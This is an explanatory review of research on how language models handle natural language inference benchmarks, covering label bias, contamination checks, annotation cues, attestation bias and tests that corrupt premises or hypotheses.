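*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three rounds of ANLI when given 50 worked examples in the prompt. Guessing gives about 33%, and the best fine-tuned system of the time reached 48.3% on the third round. The smaller versions of GPT-3 stayed at chance. On RTE, a two-label set from the old entailment competitions, the largest model scored 69.0%, slightly below a fine-tuned BERT. It also performed at chance when deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's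 researchers suspected that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text.

Part of the trouble may have been a preference for one label. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports such a preference in HANS tests on a base model three times the size of GPT-3. Without examples, the model leaned strongly towards one of the two answers and put only 70% of its probability on the two permitted answer words. Two solved examples fixed the format, but the model's answers then shifted towards the labels of those examples. Accuracy with two examples was 70.2%, and it rose to 73% when both were entailments. With more examples and an adjusted cut-off between the two answers, it reached 78.6%. The model could evidently tell entailment from non-entailment in many of the pairs, but its preference for one label hid this.

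### ChatGPT says yes too often

The first tests of ChatGPT gave it no examples. *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?* (2023) reports results on RTE, where ChatGPT scored 85.9% and GPT-3.5 scored 80.1%. The two models made opposite errors:

| | Entailment pairs correct | Other pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 78.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.6% | 90.8% |

These figures imply that about 53% of the pairs were entailments. ChatGPT must have answered "entailment" on about 59% of the pairs, and GPT-3.5 on about 42%. Most of ChatGPT's lead therefore came from answering "entailment" more often, and it did worse than GPT-3.5 on the pairs that were not entailments. The same thing happened on a set of yes/no questions about short passages, so the tendency to answer yes is probably not specific to entailment. The paper suggests that people who rated ChatGPT's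 answers during training preferred affirmative ones, but it did not test this.

RTE merges neutral and contradiction into one label, so it cannot show how a model handles neutral pairs. Early three-way tests were small. *Can ChatGPT Understand Too?* (2023) used 25 MNLI pairs per label, 75 in total, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

The prompts were also rough. One prompt in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) is "it must be entailment or contradiction or neutral that", followed by the hypothesis. Some others include a single solved example, whose answer is "neutral". Given what happened on HANS, that example alone may have pushed the models towards neutral.

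### Six base models on five test sets

Madaan and colleagues wanted to know whether developers had stopped reporting NLI scores because the tests were no longer useful. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Mixtral 8x22B. The test sets were SNLI, MNLI, HANS, the third round of ANLI, and αNLI, in which the model chooses the likelier middle of a story.

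All six are base models, trained to continue text but not yet to follow requests, so the results don't measure how a chat assistant built on the same model would answer. Each prompt listed the possible answers as lettered options, and Madaan and colleagues took the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

The prompts contained from zero to ten solved examples. Without examples, every model did poorly on everything except αNLI. One example helped a lot, and the gains were small after three or four. Larger models beat smaller ones on nearly every set, and the best reached 80% to 90% on some of them. No model passed 70% on ANLI, but the best score was well above that of a fine-tuned BERT and far above the 40.2% that GPT-3 had scored on the same round four years earlier.

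To see when the ability appears, they also trained two new Llama-type models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens (word pieces) each. The larger one overtook the fine-tuned BERT on ANLI and αNLI after about 500 billion tokens. The smaller one was still performing at chance on SNLI, MNLI and HANS when training stopped, but the released Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained for much longer, does better than chance.

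### Had the models seen the test?

SNLI and MNLI have been on the internet for years, so a high score might come from memorization. To check this, Madaan and colleagues measured the share of each test item's tokens that belonged to an eight-token sequence also found in the training data. They called items above a threshold contaminated, and compared accuracy on the whole set with accuracy on the clean items alone. If memorization were helping, accuracy should be higher on the whole set.

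Overlap between the test sets and Llama 3.1's training data made almost no difference to its scores. HANS had hardly any overlap. Large parts of SNLI, MNLI and αNLI overlapped, probably because their premises come from public texts, but the overlapping items were no easier. Nearly every ANLI item shared at least one run of text with the training data. At the strictest threshold, the model scored higher on the whole set than on the clean items, but so few clean items were left that Madaan and colleagues attributed the gap to chance.

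However, the check required knowing the training data, so the researchers ran it only on the two models they had trained themselves. The smaller model performed at chance on three of the five sets (SNLI, MNLI and HANS), so it had no inflated scores to detect there. The result for those sets therefore rests on the 70-billion-parameter model alone. The check did not directly test the 405B model or the Mistral family, whose training data may have been different.

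### Forty errors

Madaan and colleagues then read 40 MNLI pairs that the 405B model had got "wrong". In every one they found some ambiguity or room for interpretation. They print this pair as an example:

- Premise: "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit"
- Hypothesis: "Annexing Cuba is a great idea."

The official label is contradiction, which 69 of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators also chose. The other 31 chose neutral, as did the model. The majority presumably heard the speaker as sceptical, but the speaker never gives an opinion, and an idea can seem great to one side while the other side hates it. Since the instructions reserve contradiction for statements that are "definitely incorrect", neutral is arguably the better answer.

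Another printed pair shows that a "correct" answer can be just as doubtful. The premise is "Sorry but that's how it is." and the hypothesis is "This is how things are and there are no apologies about it." The model chose contradiction, the official label, but 48 of the 100 people chose entailment and 40 chose contradiction. The answer depends on whether "sorry" is a real apology or only a way of refusing to discuss the matter.

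The 405B model may still make real mistakes on MNLI. Someone who knows a model's answer and looks for a reading that supports it will often find one. The printed pairs also come from ChaosNLI, which contains only pairs that had already divided annotators, so they would be ambiguous whatever the model had answered. It matters a lot how the other pairs were chosen. If the 40 were a random sample of all the model's MNLI errors, and every judgement about them was right, plain mistakes would make up at most about 7% of its errors (with 95% confidence). If they came from the disputed pairs, they are weak evidence about the rest of its errors.

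### Three kinds of wrong answer

With 100 labels for a pair, we can tell whether an answer that differs from the official label is a minority reading. The model's answer on Cuba is one, because a good number of people chose it even though most chose something else. Jiang and de Marneffe's threshold of 20 votes in 100 is a reasonable cutoff for counting an answer as a minority reading.

Sometimes the original label is wrong. On the pair about Liddy's campaign, the 405B model chose the same label as the majority of the 100 people, but its answer still counted as an error because it didn't match the original label. The SNLI pair about the woman with headphones is a clearer case, since almost everyone rejected the original label.

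The remaining cases are plain mistakes, where hardly anyone gives the model's answer and no sensible reading supports it. Answering "contradiction" to the headphones pair would be one.

Votes alone cannot always identify a plain mistake, so someone has to read the pair. A model that answered neutral because of the invented "said the report", which nearly everyone overlooked, would be right, but judged by the votes it would look completely wrong.

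The published scores allow a rough count of bad labels. The table gives each model's accuracy on the ChaosNLI pairs, first against the original label and then against the majority of the 100 new labels.

| Model | MNLI, original | MNLI, new majority | SNLI, original | SNLI, new majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 51.0% | 55.3% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7% | 67.5% | 60.4% | 58.5% |
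| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0% | 69.7% | 64.6% | 67.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 53.2% | 49.5% | 48.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.0% | 51.5% | 63.1% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2% | 67.0% | 64.9% | 67.8% |

The MNLI part has 1,599 pairs. The 405B model matched the original label on 1,024 of them and the new majority label on 1,114. The two labels differ on about 510 pairs, and on those the model matched the new majority 90 more times than the original label. So at least 90 of its 575 official errors agreed with the new majority. The number could be as high as about 300, but only if the model's answer matched one of the two labels on every disputed pair. Bad labels therefore account for between about 16% and 52% of the model's errors on the MNLI pairs. The rest are minority readings and plain mistakes, and the table doesn't show how many there are of each.

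The gains are less regular than this one model suggests. Mixtral 8x7B did worse on MNLI with the new labels, and the 70B Llama did worse on SNLI. The 405B model is also not quite alone in gaining on all three parts of ChaosNLI, because the 8B model did so too, though by at most 1.5 points, which is about 24 pairs. (Madaan and colleagues give an average gain of five points on MNLI, while the six models in the table average four.)

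The 69.7% score is also not high, since the second panel of people reached 86%. Against the same new majorities, the 405B model beat the old RoBERTa-large classifier by about six points on MNLI but was 12 points behind it on SNLI. This may be because SNLI has its own conventions, such as the assumption that both sentences describe the same photo, and a classifier can learn these more easily from hundreds of thousands of pairs than the 405B model can from a few.

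### Where people agree, and where they don't

Madaan and colleagues sorted the pairs by the entropy of their human labels. The 405B model's accuracy was often close to its maximum on pairs where people agreed, and it fell steadily as they disagreed more. This is better evidence that the model rarely makes plain mistakes than the 40 hand-read pairs are, because an error on a pair with near-total agreement can't be explained as a minority reading. The 8B model's accuracy declined much less and was similar at several levels of disagreement, so human disagreement is a much weaker predictor of its errors.

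The curve should fall even for a model that reads each pair exactly as people do. If 48 people choose one label and 40 another, such a model will often miss the majority label. Madaan and colleagues ask whether a model should side with the majority when people are split, and they look at its full set of probabilities instead of its top answer.

They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the probabilities the models gave the lettered options with the shares of people who chose each label. Larger models came closer to people, and the two models they trained came steadily closer during training. Nie and colleagues had found no such improvement among the older classifiers. All the models were closer to the human shares than chance or BERT, but much further from them than a second panel of people was.

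The comparisons with chance, BERT and the second panel are less secure, because those older figures are distances. If the new figures are divergences, as their name suggests, the same gap gives a smaller number, so a distance of 0.30 becomes a divergence of 0.09. In that case, some or all of the models' lead over chance and BERT could come from the difference in measures, and the models would be further from the human panels than they appear. The improvement with size is more secure, since it compares new figures with each other.

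### Do the models lack word knowledge?

Some plain mistakes might come from not knowing how words relate. "A dog jumping with a ball in its mouth" entails "An animal with a ball" but not "A cat with a ball", and a reader needs to know that dogs are animals and are not cats. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that language models are still well behind people on inference that needs knowledge of word meaning and the world. Most of its evidence is old. The most recent study it cites, from 2024, tested Llama-2 and an early Mistral model on sentence pairs from computer science papers. Llama-2's best F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, was 51.8, compared with 79.8 for people without expertise and 89.3 for experts. Both models are older than Llama 3.1, so this is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

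Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2025), in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, tried to find such gaps by filling them. They took six small models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Phi-3 families and looked up the words of each pair in ConceptNet, a public database of relations between concepts. They sorted the relations they found into four groups:

- the hypothesis uses a more general word or a synonym (dog, animal)
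- it uses an opposite, or a different thing of the same kind (dog, cat)
- it uses a more specific word (person, man)
- its word has no known relation to the premise.

The model then answered the same question four times, each time with a different group of relations in the prompt. A decision tree, a set of if-then rules learned from labelled pairs, combined the four answers into one.

The tree often gave better answers than the model did unaided. Llama 3.1's score on SNLI rose from 63.1% to 74.7%, and Gemma 2's from 73.6% to 78.9%. Phi-3 Medium, which already scored 87.4%, did not improve significantly. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez conclude that the word relations fill gaps in the models' knowledge, and that models need structured knowledge, not just more data.

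Their own comparisons make me-too gains like these hard to credit to word knowledge.

On a set of 1,104 diagnostic pairs, adding the raw ConceptNet relations to the prompt barely changed Llama 3.2's score, which was 60.0% without them and 59.8% with them. Sorting the relations into groups raised it to 61.5%, and the decision tree raised it to 63.5%. Phi-3 Medium went from 76.8% to 77.9% over the same steps. On another dataset, a simple majority vote over the four answers was no better than asking once.

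So most of the gain depends on the tree, which is trained on correct labels. The tree could be correcting a model's preference for one answer, as the adjusted cut-off did on HANS. The diagnostic scores for Llama 3.2 fit this explanation. Its F1 score rose from 54.3 to 64.1 on non-entailment and fell from 64.4 to 62.9 on entailment, as one would expect if the tree mainly reduced the number of yes answers.

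Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez argue that a tree could find a pattern in the four answers only if the relations were useful. But a consistent bias in the model would also produce a pattern. A tree trained on answers to prompts with irrelevant word pairs would help to separate these explanations, and their comparisons do not include one. The relations are also sometimes wrong. One worked example lists the long-sleeved white shirt in its premise as a kind of t-shirt.

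## Answers that do not come from the premise

A model can pick a label without using the premise, even if it interprets every word correctly. Its training text may have stated the hypothesis as a fact, or the hypothesis may contain words that often go with a particular label. Either can lead to correct answers on a test, so accuracy alone won't reveal the problem. Researchers look for it by changing or deleting the premise and checking whether the answers change.

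### The random-premise test

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023), McKenna, Li and colleagues tested three older models: Meta's LLaMA (65 billion parameters), Google's PaLM (540 billion) and a GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI. Most of their pairs of statements came from Levy/Holt, a dataset of short statements in which a verb phrase connects two things. "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand", but the reverse doesn't hold. They used only pairs like this, where entailment holds in one direction. The test set had 1,784 of them, half of them entailments. Since both statements in a pair mention the same two things, the verb phrases alone decide the answer.

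Each prompt began with four solved examples. It then joined the two statements into one sentence, such as "If kanamycin kills infections, then kanamycin is useful in infections", and offered the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction. Neutral and contradiction both counted as "no entailment".

The random-premise test then works as follows:

1. Start with a pair such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas", which is an entailment.
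2. Keep the hypothesis and the names, but replace the premise's verb phrase with a random one from another pair that also links a person to a place. The premise might become "George Bush resided in Texas".
3. Label the new pair "no entailment", because two random verb phrases seldom have anything to do with each other.
4. Ask the model about the new pair.
5. In a separate prompt, show the model only the hypothesis and ask whether it is true, false or unknown.
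6. Compare how often the model answers "entailment" on the hypotheses it called true and on the others.

When premises and hypotheses were paired at random, GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the pairs whose hypothesis it called true and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias, on the theory that the training text supports the hypotheses the models call true.

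Some random premises entail the hypothesis by accident. McKenna and colleagues checked the new pairs by hand and judged 9.6% to be real entailments, with another 3.8% undecided. Suppose GPT-3.5 called half of the hypotheses true, and every accidental entailment fell in that half and got the right answer. The model would still have been wrong on about 27% of the other pairs in that half. Accidental entailments can therefore explain part of the gap, but they could explain nearly all of it only if the undecided pairs were also entailments in that half, which is unlikely.

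The same experiment also shows that GPT-3.5 did use the premise. For hypotheses it called true, it answered "entailment" 77.6% of the time with the original premises and 41.3% of the time with random ones. A model that ignored the premise would have given the same answers both times. So the bias makes GPT-3.5 more likely to answer "entailment", and a random premise only partly offsets it.

### Taking the names away

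If models recall facts by the names in them, hiding the names should weaken the effect. McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with type labels, so that "India exports tons of rice" became "location X exports tons of food Y". In two other versions, they used real names of the same type, rare in news text in one version and common in the other. None of these swaps changes the right answer. The table gives the percentage of true entailments that each model found.

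| Model | Original names | Type labels | Rare names | Common names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 68.4 | 66.9 | 63.8 | 53.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.3 | 75.7 | 66.5 | 55.3 |
| PaLM-540B | 76.2 | 50.8 | 58.7 | 52.4 |

All three models found fewer entailments when the original names were replaced, and each found fewer with common replacements than with rare ones. McKenna and colleagues conclude that the more text about a name a model was trained on, the worse it is at new inferences involving that name.

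These figures don't count the pairs wrongly labelled "entailment". Combined with the share of GPT-3.5's "entailment" answers that were right, they imply that it gave that answer on about 74% of the original pairs, 58% of those with type labels and 40% of those with common names, though only half were entailments. Its overall accuracy changed little, at 68%, 68% and 65%. Changing the names mostly made GPT-3.5 less likely to answer "entailment", without making it much worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart. PaLM's accuracy fell more, from about 74% to 69% and 65%. Some of the new sentences are odd ("Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies"), which may also have affected the results.

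Attestation bias lowers a test score only when recalled facts and labels disagree. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and both are true, so a model that answers from memory gets the pair right. It gets the reversed pair wrong, because "Google owns YouTube" doesn't entail "Google bought YouTube", even though Google did buy it. McKenna and colleagues scored the two kinds of pair separately, on a scale where guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100. GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 where memory and label agreed and 10.8 where they disagreed. LLaMA fell from 65.5 to 8.1, and PaLM from 79.1 to 31.5.

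Recalled facts can't explain the whole drop. When type labels replace the names, there is almost nothing to recall, yet GPT-3.5 still scored 67.1 on the first group and 18.8 on the second. The two groups presumably differ in their verb phrases as well as their names.

### Common words in the hypothesis

Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones. "Sprint" is rarer than "run", and sprinting entails running, so a model could do fairly well by answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has the more common verb phrase. To isolate this tendency, McKenna and colleagues used random premises, replaced names with type labels, and checked how common each phrase is in Google's collection of scanned books. They excluded the third of the pairs whose phrases were about equally common. When the hypothesis had the more common phrase, LLaMA was 1.6 times as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly,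 GPT-3.5 1.8 times and PaLM 2.0 times. With the original names, frequency affected scores less than recalled facts did. Each model scored about 10 points lower when frequency favored the wrong label.

In a smaller test, GPT-4's F1 score was 14.8 points above a guessing baseline when the truth of the hypothesis agreed with the label, and 5.6 points above it when the two disagreed. The test used votes by the three older models, not GPT-4's own judgments, to decide which hypotheses to count as true.

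Researchers at Edinburgh have since tried to use the bias or remove it. In *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) have a model rewrite the premise as several statements it takes to be true, then combine its answers to the new pairs. In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tune models on inferences that are valid but contrary to fact, so recalled facts do not help.

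The same kind of training data appears in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025), which repeats the frequency test on newer models. The paper splits the Levy/Holt pairs by whether the more common phrase pointed to the right label or the wrong one. The scores below are areas under a curve, on a different scale from those above.

| Model | Frequency helps | Frequency misleads | Helps, after training | Misleads, after training |
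|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

All four models did better when frequency helped, so the bias persisted after the models of 2023. With fine-tuning, scores on misleading pairs hardly changed, while the three smaller models became much better at the other pairs. The paper concludes that fine-tuning makes models rely on frequency more, but the same pattern would appear if the models had learned to infer the general from the specific. In WordNet, a database of word meanings, general verbs such as "talk" are about three times as common as specific ones such as "whisper", so frequency is a reasonable clue to entailment when nothing better is available. The paper also cautions that results from one 70-billion-parameter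 model may not hold for much larger ones.

### People use what they know too

People may well say that "George Bush lives in Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas," because they know he is one. The usual definition of entailment lets readers use background knowledge. A prompt that defines entailment as "most likely true given the premise" seems to encourage this answer, because a hypothesis already known to be true remains most likely true given any premise that doesn't cast doubt on it. Under that definition, some of the false alarms in the random-premise test are reasonable answers.

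The prompt that McKenna and colleagues used weakens this defence. One of its four solved examples was "If Google owns Youtube, then Google bought Youtube", labelled "neutral" because ownership can come about in other ways. The conclusion is true, so the example shows that a true conclusion is not enough for entailment. When they also told GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true, its false alarm rate fell only from 41.3% to 39.0%. But they gave the random premises only to models, so there is no human rate for comparison.

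Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) made the nearest comparison in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, giving the same problems to people and to Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and several versions of PaLM 2. One set of problems was a simple form of NLI. For example, one item began "If puddles are bigger than seas, then", and the choices were "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". People and models mostly chose the second, which follows from the premise, and their prior knowledge had no statistically significant effect on accuracy.

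Syllogisms were harder. The premises "all students read" and "some people who read also write essays" don't imply that some students write essays, since the essay writers might all be non-students. People often accept the argument anyway because its conclusion is plausible. Far fewer accept it if "write essays" becomes "are professors". All of the models showed the same tendency, and in both people and models the main effect was a bias toward calling an argument valid when its conclusion was believable.

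Newer models still sometimes give answers that don't follow from the premises. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that reasons step by step and still accepts "No birds are cows" from premises that don't support it. According to *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), reasoning models tend to judge arguments by formal validity, while models without a reasoning stage tend to judge them by their everyday reading.

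Whether answering from memory instead of the premise is a fault depends on the task. McKenna and colleagues imagine a program that answers staff questions from a company's rulebook. If it fills gaps in the rulebook with rules the model learned in training, it misstates the company's policy, even if most companies have those rules. Such recall can have little effect on SNLI, because its hypotheses describe strangers in photographs, and the model has no facts about them to recall.

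### Labels that show in the hypothesis

The hypotheses people wrote for SNLI have a different weakness, as they often contain clues to the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier whose only input was the hypothesis. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs and about 53% of the MNLI pairs correctly, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

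The workers wrote quickly and fell into habits. One premise describes a woman on a loading dock who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men. For the entailment, a worker wrote only that there are "at least three people" on the dock. The neutral hypothesis adds a motive, supporting her family. The contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

People can easily write an entailment by making the premise vaguer, so words like "animal", "outdoors" and "some" suggest entailment. Neutral hypotheses often add a purpose, a cause or an adjective, with words like "tall", "sad" and "because". Contradictions often contain "no", "nobody" or "never", or an activity that rules out most others, such as sleeping. Length is also a cue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Some of these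 habits may come from the SNLI instructions, which included an example where running dogs became "animals outdoors" in the entailment and puppies ran "to catch a stick" in the neutral hypothesis.

These cues do not make the labels wrong. A hypothesis with "nobody" in it usually contradicts a caption about somebody, and a careful reader would give the same answer as the classifier. A model could therefore get 67% of the test right without the premise, but this does not show that any particular model does so.

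Three of the best models of the time had been trained on pairs with these same cues, so Gururangan and colleagues retested them on the "hard" pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. The strongest model scored 86.5% on all of SNLI, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The drop suggests that the models used the cues, but it doesn't show how much, because a hypothesis whose wording points to the wrong label may also be harder to judge or have a doubtful label. Still, 72.7% is more than twice what guessing would score, so the models must have been getting something from the premise.

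### Hypotheses written by language models

Language models leave stronger cues to the label in the hypotheses they write than SNLI's crowdworkers did. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received and had each write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. They then trained a BERT classifier on each set to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. The classifiers scored between 86% and 96% on the models' hypotheses, compared with 72% on SNLI's own.

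The models reuse the same phrases when they write hypotheses. GPT-4 contradicted "Two women are hiking in the wilderness" by putting the women in a swimming pool. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set GPT-4 wrote, which contains about 44,500 contradictions. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. A classifier given only ten words could correctly label more than 60% of any model's hypotheses.

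Most of these hypotheses were labeled correctly, however. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with the intended label on 94.3% of GPT-4's and 92.7% of SNLI's. For example, a hypothesis that someone is swimming in a pool does contradict a premise that they are hiking in the wilderness. The experiment shows that GPT-4 read the premises well enough to write correct hypotheses, but that its hypotheses lacked variety. This could let a later model score well on a test built this way without reading the premises.

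### Pairs without their nouns

If the cues are strong enough, a model should do fairly well on pairs that a person can hardly understand. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026) tests this on recent models by corrupting MNLI, the three rounds of ANLI and several other datasets in up to 19 ways, such as removing every noun or verb, keeping only the nouns and verbs, shuffling the words, or deleting the premise. Without its nouns, the SNLI pair about the dogs and the couch would read "Two are running through a" and "The are sitting on a".

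They ran four models on their own machines: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B, and the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo 3, whose training text is public. They ran GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 on a provider's servers. Only Grok reasoned before answering, and they tested it on 400 items per task. For comparison, they fine-tuned older classifiers such as RoBERTa.

They measured how much of its lead over guessing each system kept:

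$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{corrupted}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c}$$

Here $s$ is a system's score and $c$ is the score from guessing, which is one third with three labels. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on clean MNLI and 72.8% with the nouns removed, so it kept $(72.8-33.3)/(87.8-33.3)$, or 72%, of its lead over guessing.

Corrupted text also pushes models towards one label, which lowers their accuracy even when they can still tell the pairs apart. When nouns were removed from the MNLI pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 87% of them the same label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore subtracted each label's average score across all pairs from its score on each pair, then picked the label with the highest result. This raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 22% to 49%. They could not correct Mistral Large 3 or Grok this way because those models returned no scores.

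The first three columns of the table show how much of its lead each model kept on the old datasets. The last two are for newly written pairs.

| Model | MNLI, no premise | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | New pairs in MNLI's style, no nouns | New pairs without cues, no nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27% | 63% | 29% | 72% | 47% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 39% | 70% | 19% | 75% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32% | 68% | 14% | 73% | 54% |
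| Muse Glimmer 30B | 17% | 47% | 25% | 54% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 56% | 26% | 60% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29% | 49% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
| Mistral Large 3 | – | 36% | 23% | 52% | 37% |
| Grok 4.7 | – | 43% | 38% | 50% | 42% |

Every model that answered directly kept much more of its lead on MNLI than on ANLI, whose writers were trying to fool a model and so had reason to avoid obvious cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the difference lies in the datasets. Cues probably explain part of it, but ANLI's questions also depend more on details. When only the numbers were removed, the four open models lost 2% to 4% of their lead on MNLI and 29% to 35% on ANLI. Deleting nouns from a pair about who did what, and when, may leave the model with less information to judge from.

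The first column is the best evidence on whether the models read the premise. On MNLI, deleting the premise hurt their performance far more than deleting the nouns from both texts. GPT-4o kept 56% of its lead without the nouns and 26% without the premise, so about half of that 56% came from the rest of the premise and the remainder from the hypothesis alone.

### New pairs that no model had seen

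The other possible explanation is memory, since a model might recognise a damaged pair from its training data. The overlap check on Llama 3.1 found no sign that having seen the text in training helped, and neither did Talman and Chatzikyriakidis. They compared pairs whose premise appears in OLMo's training text with the rest, in 80 combinations of model, dataset and corruption. Only seven differences were statistically significant, and they went in both directions. Four would be expected by chance.

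Because such checks miss paraphrased copies, the researchers also made new pairs. They took premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and dropped any sentence that shared a run of 13 words with OLMo 2's training text, the closest text to OLMo 3's that they could search. Two models that were not in the test, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote an entailment, a neutral hypothesis and a contradiction for each premise. The models did this once in MNLI's style and once under instructions to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

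Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended labels, and their labels matched the intended ones on 85.6% of the model-written pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only pairs where the labels matched and nobody had reported a problem. That left 168 pairs in MNLI's style, 148 pairs without cues, and 52 pairs taken from revisions of Wikipedia articles. Most pairs had a label from only one volunteer, and the filter removed disputed pairs like those in ChaosNLI.

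A classifier trained on MNLI's hypotheses got 65.5% of the MNLI-style pairs right without the premise, compared with 54.3% on MNLI. The new pairs therefore have stronger cues than MNLI's, as the results on GPT-4's hypotheses suggest. On the pairs without cues, the classifier got 41.9% right. With so few pairs, that is only just distinguishable from guessing.

If the models had relied on memory to label MNLI pairs, they should have done badly on both kinds of new pair, whereas if they had relied on cues, they should have done better on the MNLI-style pairs. With the nouns removed, all eight did better on the MNLI-style pairs, though DeepSeek did so by only four points. The eight results are not independent, because the models were tested on the same pairs, and the two sets also differ in other ways, such as the length of their hypotheses. Still, this is good evidence that the models can use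 cues when the text is damaged, even in pairs they haven't seen before.

When only nouns and verbs remained, the pattern reversed in the seven models tested. They kept 42% to 59% of their lead on the MNLI-style pairs and 62% to 74% on the cue-free pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis take this as a sign that the models had relied on small words such as "not", which this corruption removes. But removing "not" also changes what a sentence means, which weakens this evidence. A sentence saying that a bamboo seller "is not taking money for any of her sticks" becomes "woman is taking money sticks", which fits the premise quite well, so a careful reader would also miss the contradiction. Of the MNLI-style contradictions, 39% contain a negation, compared with none of the cue-free ones.

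On undamaged text, each of the eight models correctly labelled between 93% and 98% of the pairs without cues. The label of these pairs is almost impossible to predict from the hypothesis alone, so the models must have used the premise. The pairs were easy, but the result shows that these models can do NLI without exploiting cues.

### When the model already knows the answer

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested a dataset without such cues, 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical collection that pairs each question with passages of evidence. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer. Yet when they deleted the evidence, five language models kept 64% to 89% of their lead over guessing, compared with 26% to 51% for the same models on MNLI without the premise. The models had most likely learned the relevant biology during training.

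This resembles attestation bias, except that here the recalled facts usually agree with the labels, so relying on them raises the score. As the evidence got worse, most of the models answered "yes" more often, and nearly all of their new mistakes were on questions whose answer was "no". GPT-4o gained only five points from having the evidence, so its BioASQ score is a poor measure of how well it reads the passages.

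## One model's answers against the human distribution

Madaan and colleagues compared base models' answers with the human label distributions. Lee, An and Thorne had run the first direct test of instruction-tuned models a year earlier, in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (2023).

### Counting answers and reading probabilities

Lee and colleagues used two of the usual ways to get a distribution from a model. Their version of repeated sampling, which they call Monte Carlo estimation, goes as follows:

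1. Put the pair to the model with the three labels as options, in random order.
2. Sample an answer at temperature 1, so that each answer turns up as often as the model's own probabilities dictate.
3. Match the answer to a label using a hand-made list of accepted wordings.
4. Repeat, 500 times in the main tests, and take each label's share of the answers.

Their version of first-token probabilities, log probability estimation, needs only one query:

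1. Number the options and ask for a number.
2. Read off the five likeliest next tokens and their probabilities. (OpenAI's interface returned no more than five.)
3. Add up the probabilities of the tokens that stand for the same label, and ignore the rest.
4. Divide each label's total $P_j$ by the total for all three labels:

$$p_j=\frac{P_j}{P_1+P_2+P_3}$$

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.60 to the number for entailment, 0.20 to the number for neutral, and the rest to tokens that aren't answers. Entailment then gets 0.60/0.80, or 75%, and neutral gets 25%. Contradiction gets zero if its number is not among the five most likely tokens.

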